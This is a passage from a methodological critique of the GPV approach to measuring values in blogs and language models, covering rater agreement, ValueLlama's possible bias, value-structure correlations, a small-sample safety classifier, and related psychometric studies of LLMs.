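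Milkova and Rudnev avoid the problem by measuring only the values expressed in posts on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and not the values of the people who wrote them. They used the judgement of human experts as their benchmark, but the experts often disagreed. When three experts judged whether posts expressed Conformity, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across all ten values, the mean kappa was 0.30. Agreement rose to 0.60 when a different set of experts could assign several values to the same post.

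GPT-4, which labelled the training data for Milkova and Rudnev's model, leaned towards Openness to Change. It labelled 9.9% of the posts that experts had placed under Conservation as Openness to Change, while the opposite disagreement occurred in only 1.8% of cases. For example, the experts linked posts about wanting to be healthy to Conservation, as a concern with safety, while GPT-4 seemed to treat them as posts about self-improvement.

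GPV's averages for the bloggers put Stimulation and Self-Direction near the top and the three Conservation values at the bottom. This pattern resembles the errors in *AI and My Values* and in Chetvergov and colleagues' study of Russian texts, where language models overstated Openness to Change and understated Conservation. Young people who kept blogs in 2004 may really have had those priorities. Without questionnaire answers from them, there is no way to tell how much of the pattern comes from the bloggers and how much from the models.

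### GPV as a yardstick for other research

Researchers have nonetheless begun to treat GPV's scores as established facts about people. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPV to profile 15,571 real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare. They wanted to build AI agents that imitate individual users, and they used the profiles both to guide the agents and to check whether a simulated population was as varied as the real one. Three of the paper's six authors also worked on GPV.

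Asking a language model to reason at length about a user's values made the simulated population too uniform. The variance in value scores was 35% lower than among the real users after two rounds of reasoning and 41% lower after four. With the paper's own system, the variance was within about 1% of the real users' variance.

The GPV study's human evidence consists of the 791 blogs, and the study compared GPV with questionnaires only when the respondents were language models. It therefore supports neither of the claims Zhang and colleagues make to justify using GPV, that it has been "extensively tested with real human subjects" and that it is more stable and valid than human self-reports. They have better support for saying that GPV is free of reactivity, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. The bloggers posted years earlier, so they could not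 have adjusted their writing to suit GPV, although they did write for an audience.

Yelp reviews and Foursquare data are also quite different from blogs. A Yelp review is about a business, so it will often mention pleasure whatever its author values most. Foursquare data record where people went and when. Ponizovskiy and colleagues warn that text-based measures depend on how much a text expresses values, which a personal diary does more than a warehouse logbook. A list of places visited is closer to the logbook, and Ye and colleagues did not test GPV on anything similar.

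The comparison between real and simulated users depends less on GPV's accuracy than the individual profiles do. If GPV overstates Stimulation equally in both populations, much of the error cancels out, but the error may not be equal. ValueLlama's scores reflect how clearly a sentence supports a value, so an agent that spells out its motives will score closer to +1 or −1 than a person who only hints at the same ones. Part of the apparent uniformity could therefore come from language models writing more explicitly.

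Zhang and colleagues' results on behaviour could supply the predictive evidence that the blog study lacks. On users it had not seen in training, their system predicted the type of place a person would visit next with 32% accuracy, compared with 23% for similar models trained without value profiles. It matched users' Yelp ratings 47% of the time, compared with 43%. But the system also had an extra component, trained to pick the candidate action closest to what real users did, and this may account for the gain. Giving each agent a randomly chosen user's profile would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, GPV's scores were not contributing to it.

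## What the tests on language models show

### Models, questions and rival tools

Ye and colleagues also applied GPV to 17 language models from 2023 and 2024. The set includes GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 13 of the models have seven billion parameters or fewer, and six are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5.

The study uses Schwartz's ten values and three other lists. One has the six dimensions of the Values Survey Module (VSM), which Geert Hofstede designed to compare national cultures. Another has fourteen values from the Life Values Inventory, such as Privacy and Creativity. The last has five values from a scale of the need for closure, which is the wish for order and definite answers.

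A model writes only when someone prompts it, so the researchers needed questions. They had GPT-4o write five for each value and told it to use dilemmas, because direct questions tend to draw bland approval. In one question for Self-Direction, a team member disagrees with the group's plan, and the model must answer, "Do you follow your own path or conform to the team's plan? Why?" GPV then scored the answers the same way as the blogs.

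The study compares GPV with two other tools, ordinary questionnaires and ValueBench. ValueBench turns a statement, such as that everyone deserves equal rights, into a question from a user who asks whether to believe it. Another language model then rates from 0 to 10 how far the answer leans towards yes. Unlike these questions, which invite agreement, GPV's dilemmas require the model to make a choice.

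### Stability

Of GPV's 19,910 scores for Schwartz's values, 86.8% had the same sign as the model's average for that value. As with the bloggers, guessing the usual sign for each value does almost as well, at 86.5% when calculated from the published counts. Knowing which model wrote an answer therefore corrects only 53 predictions.

The gain is so small because the models' average scores mostly have the same signs. All 17 models have positive averages for six of the values and negative averages for Conformity, so only the signs for Tradition, Hedonism and Power differ between models. The scores are also spread very unevenly across the values, with about 423 scored perceptions per model for Achievement and about 12 for Power.

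### The circle of values

To check construct validity, Ye and colleagues treated each of the 17 models as one respondent and correlated their scores for each pair of Schwartz's values. With the questionnaires and ValueBench, nearly all the correlations were positive, even between values that should conflict. GPV's results were closer to the theory, as neighbouring values correlated positively and distant values negatively.

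The researchers blame response bias for the other tools' results, and their tables show clear examples. On the Life Values Inventory, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.6 out of 1 on all fourteen values, and Yi-6B scored the maximum on all of them. Even after centring, the questionnaires and ValueBench did not reproduce the circle.

A further check used pairs of similar values from different theories, which ought to correlate positively.

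| Pair of values | Questionnaires | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Avoidance and Discomfort with Ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and Self-Direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and Hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for Others and Benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV has the highest average, although ValueBench does much better on the last pair. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, and a single unusual model can produce a correlation that large. Vicuna-7B has by far the lowest GPV scores for both Individualism and Self-Direction. Without it, the correlation between them falls from 0.61 to −0.04, as calculated from the published scores. The correlations for the two pairs at 0.65 barely change when Vicuna-7B is removed, so they are more convincing.

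Vicuna-7B also has no questionnaire scores for Schwartz's values, and Gemma 2B has only one, for Tradition. The questionnaire correlations therefore use even fewer models, and they exclude the model that produced GPV's result for Individualism.

Many of GPV's scores are also near the maximum. All 17 models score between 0.87 and 0.97 on Achievement and between 0.87 and 1.00 on Benevolence. Correlations involving these values depend on differences of a few hundredths, which scoring errors could easily produce.

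### Where the structure comes from

The main objection to this evidence is that the circle may come from ValueLlama. Ye and colleagues suggest that GPV does well because ValueLlama learned from its training how values relate to one another. They see this as a strength, since it makes the measurements more coherent. But if ValueLlama has already learned to treat Self-Direction and Conformity as conflicting, finding that conflict in its scores is weak evidence about the models it rated.

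Suppose a model's answer yields the perception "Prefers to pursue their own vision over the team's plan". ValueLlama would probably score it as supporting Self-Direction and opposing Conformity. A model that writes more sentences like this will score higher on Self-Direction and lower on Conformity. Across many models, the two values will then correlate negatively simply because ValueLlama uses the same sentences to score both. The dilemmas add to the effect, since GPT-4o was instructed to set values against each other.

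The researchers' other explanation is that free-form answers are more reliable than forced ratings. This may be true, but it can't fully explain the difference, because ValueBench also scores free-form answers and doesn't recover the circle. The rater or the use of dilemmas must account for at least part of the difference.

To separate the rater's contribution from the models', researchers could pool the perceptions from all 17 models, assign them at random to 17 imaginary models and repeat the analysis. The imaginary models wouldn't differ systematically in their values, so if the circle still appeared, it would have to come from how ValueLlama labels individual sentences. Researchers could also measure each value from a different set of answers, so that no perception counted towards two values. If the circle still appeared in this second test, it would be much better evidence about the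 models.

### Predicting safety

Ye and colleagues next tested whether a model's values predict how safe it is. They took safety scores for the 17 models from SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that tests how models handle harmful requests. A linear classifier then learned to judge which of two models was safer. It multiplies each value score by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *s* for each model, and compares the totals:

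probability that model A is safer than model B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The researchers trained the classifier's weights on nine models, used four more to choose which version to keep, and tested that version on the last four. They repeated this with 30 random splits. The classifier picked the safer model 85.6% of the time with GPV's scores, 67.8% with ValueBench's and 56.7% with the questionnaires', where guessing would give 50%.

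Four test models form only six pairs, so each mistake lowers accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Accuracy varied greatly between splits, with a standard deviation of 14 points for GPV and 26 for the questionnaires. Repeating the split 30 times makes the result depend less on any one split, but the repeats all use the same 17 models, so they don't test whether the result would hold for others.

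The 85.6% is also the best of 15 results, because the researchers tried every combination of the four value lists and reported the most accurate one for each tool. For GPV, that was the VSM alone. The other fourteen combinations scored between 57% and 76%, with Schwartz's values alone at 73%. Reporting only the best result raised the scores of all three tools, but GPV's typical accuracy of about 72% is not far above ValueBench's best. Adding Schwartz's values to the VSM lowered accuracy to 76%, which suggests overfitting, since the classifier then had to learn sixteen weights from only nine models.

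The comparison was also uneven because GPV analysed the models' answers to 100 prompts from SALAD-Bench's own data, while the other tools used their usual questions. Models often mention the law or the danger to others when they refuse a harmful request, but not when they comply, so GPV was analysing samples of much the same behaviour that the safety scores summarise. The researchers present this as an advantage, because GPV can measure values in the context that matters. That could be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that values measured in one setting predict safety in another. A fairer test would use GPV's scores from the everyday dilemmas, or compare GPV with a simple count of refusals in the same 100 answers.

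In the VSM classifier, Long Term Orientation raised predicted safety most (a weight of 0.80), while Individualism (−0.84) and Power Distance (−0.81) lowered it most. Ye and colleagues suggest that such findings could guide efforts to make models safer, but the weights are weak evidence for that because they were learned from only nine models at a time.

### A value system built for language models

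Schwartz developed his theory for people, so the Peking University group went on to use GPV to derive a list of values for language models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, began with a large collection of text that models had written. Kaleido, the specialised value model, named the values in it, and filtering out near-duplicates left 123. The researchers then wrote one question about each value and put all 123 to 33 models, each under 21 different system prompts. GPV scored the resulting 693 combinations of model and prompt on every value, and a statistical method called principal component analysis grouped values that rose and fell together. It produced five factors:

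- Social Responsibility, which includes equity, empathy and teamwork
- Risk-Taking, which includes boldness, adventure and challenge
- Rule-Following, which includes order, responsibility and prudence
- Self-Competence, which includes confidence, impact and proactivity
- Rationality, which includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence

Twenty of the 21 prompts tell the model what to value, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules and laws. The factors therefore largely describe how models act out assigned values, which may differ from how models vary without such prompts. The 693 combinations are far from independent, since they come from only 33 models.

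The objection about the rater is stronger here because GPV used every answer to score all 123 values, many of which are close in meaning. A sentence about treating people fairly will tend to raise the scores for both Equity and Equality, and values that ValueLlama scores as near-synonyms will end up in the same factor whatever the models are like.

The new system's five factors fit held-out data better than Schwartz's values on most measures, but the fit is still poor. On the comparative fit index, where psychologists usually look for at least 0.90, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56, and his ten values 0.23. On one standard measure of error, the five factors did slightly worse than both.

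In the safety test, the five factors predicted the safer model 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups and 74% for his ten values. The researchers did not include the VSM, which had reached 86% in the original study. They reused the earlier set-up, so its small test sets and reliance on SALAD-Bench's own prompts remain problems. Picking the best of many results is less of a concern because they compared only three systems.

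In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model's profile holds across settings. They measured 17 models twice, once with ordinary value questions and once with prompts from SALAD-Bench. The correlation between a model's two profiles averaged 0.87, but for an early version of Mistral 7B it was only 0.19. That model was also among the least safe, and across all 17 models, those with more consistent profiles tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.73). A profile based on everyday dilemmas may therefore be least informative about the less safe models, where checking matters more.

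### Questionnaires, text and behaviour

Using GPV on language models assumes that their free-form text reveals more than their answers to questionnaires. The best recent support comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras wrote a questionnaire about habits typical of chatbots, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and compared 25 models' answers with people's ratings of what the models wrote. The average correlation between the two was 0.09. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

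Language models that judged the same text agreed with people much better, at 0.51 on average, which is encouraging for a tool like GPV. But on one trait, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. Contreras calls this pattern suggestive rather than established. If the pattern is real, AI raters may share a bias in favor of AI assistants that human readers lack. Ye and colleagues had people check the perceptions drawn from blogs but report no such check for those drawn from the models' answers.

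Other work suggests that the choice of questionnaire matters. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire, one on broad personality traits and one on intentions in a specific task, such as how carefully the model meant to play a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated at 0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks, about as well as in people. Broad traits predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

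In separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models, especially for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. It persisted most for implicit bias, where the models behaved almost identically each time. The study did not test values, but Schwartz's values are also meant to apply across situations. Even if GPV avoids the unreliability of questionnaires, it may still predict specific behaviour poorly because the values it measures are so broad.

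Models' values also shift with the situation. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten recent models' PVQ answers with their responses to concrete conflicts, such as mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. In the conflicts, Benevolence and Tradition became more important for all ten models, and Conformity became less important for nine. Telling two of the models to follow a single value moved that value to first place every time. Demanding an immediate, binding choice made Security more important for all ten models.

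These results support GPV's emphasis on measuring values in context, but they count against summing up a model in one profile, as GPV's tables do. A GPV score describes how a model answered one set of questions under one system prompt. The value-conflict study also depends on GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and scored the answers, though its scores agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

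*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic challenge about what a rater can read from text, because the values a text seems to express often differ from those of the people who agree with it. Han, Choi and colleagues asked 681 people to rate how closely various pieces of advice matched their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with each person's PVQ scores. People who agreed with advice telling a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends tended to score higher on Achievement (a correlation of 0.49) and lower on Benevolence (−0.34), although a reader might take that advice as a sign of Benevolence.

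The researchers also tested 20 items from each of two existing datasets, in which people or language models had labelled the values they saw in a text. Only one item from the first dataset and two from the second matched their original labels. If this holds generally, ValueLlama could correctly judge what a sentence expresses and still be wrong about the writer's values.

The finding is less decisive than it looks, because around 40 people rated each item and correlations from such small groups are noisy. In the main dataset, Han and colleagues kept 549 of the 5,200 links they tested between texts and values. Chance could produce about 220 links that pass their threshold. Some of the surprising links, perhaps including the one about loneliness, are probably due to chance.

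Even so, Value Portrait and GPV give conflicting results for language models. When Han and colleagues used Value Portrait to have 44 models rate the same pieces of advice, most scored low on Achievement, whereas all 17 models in the GPV study scored close to the maximum. The studies tested different sets of models, and Value Portrait measures how each value ranks against the others, while GPV measures only how favourably a model writes about that value.
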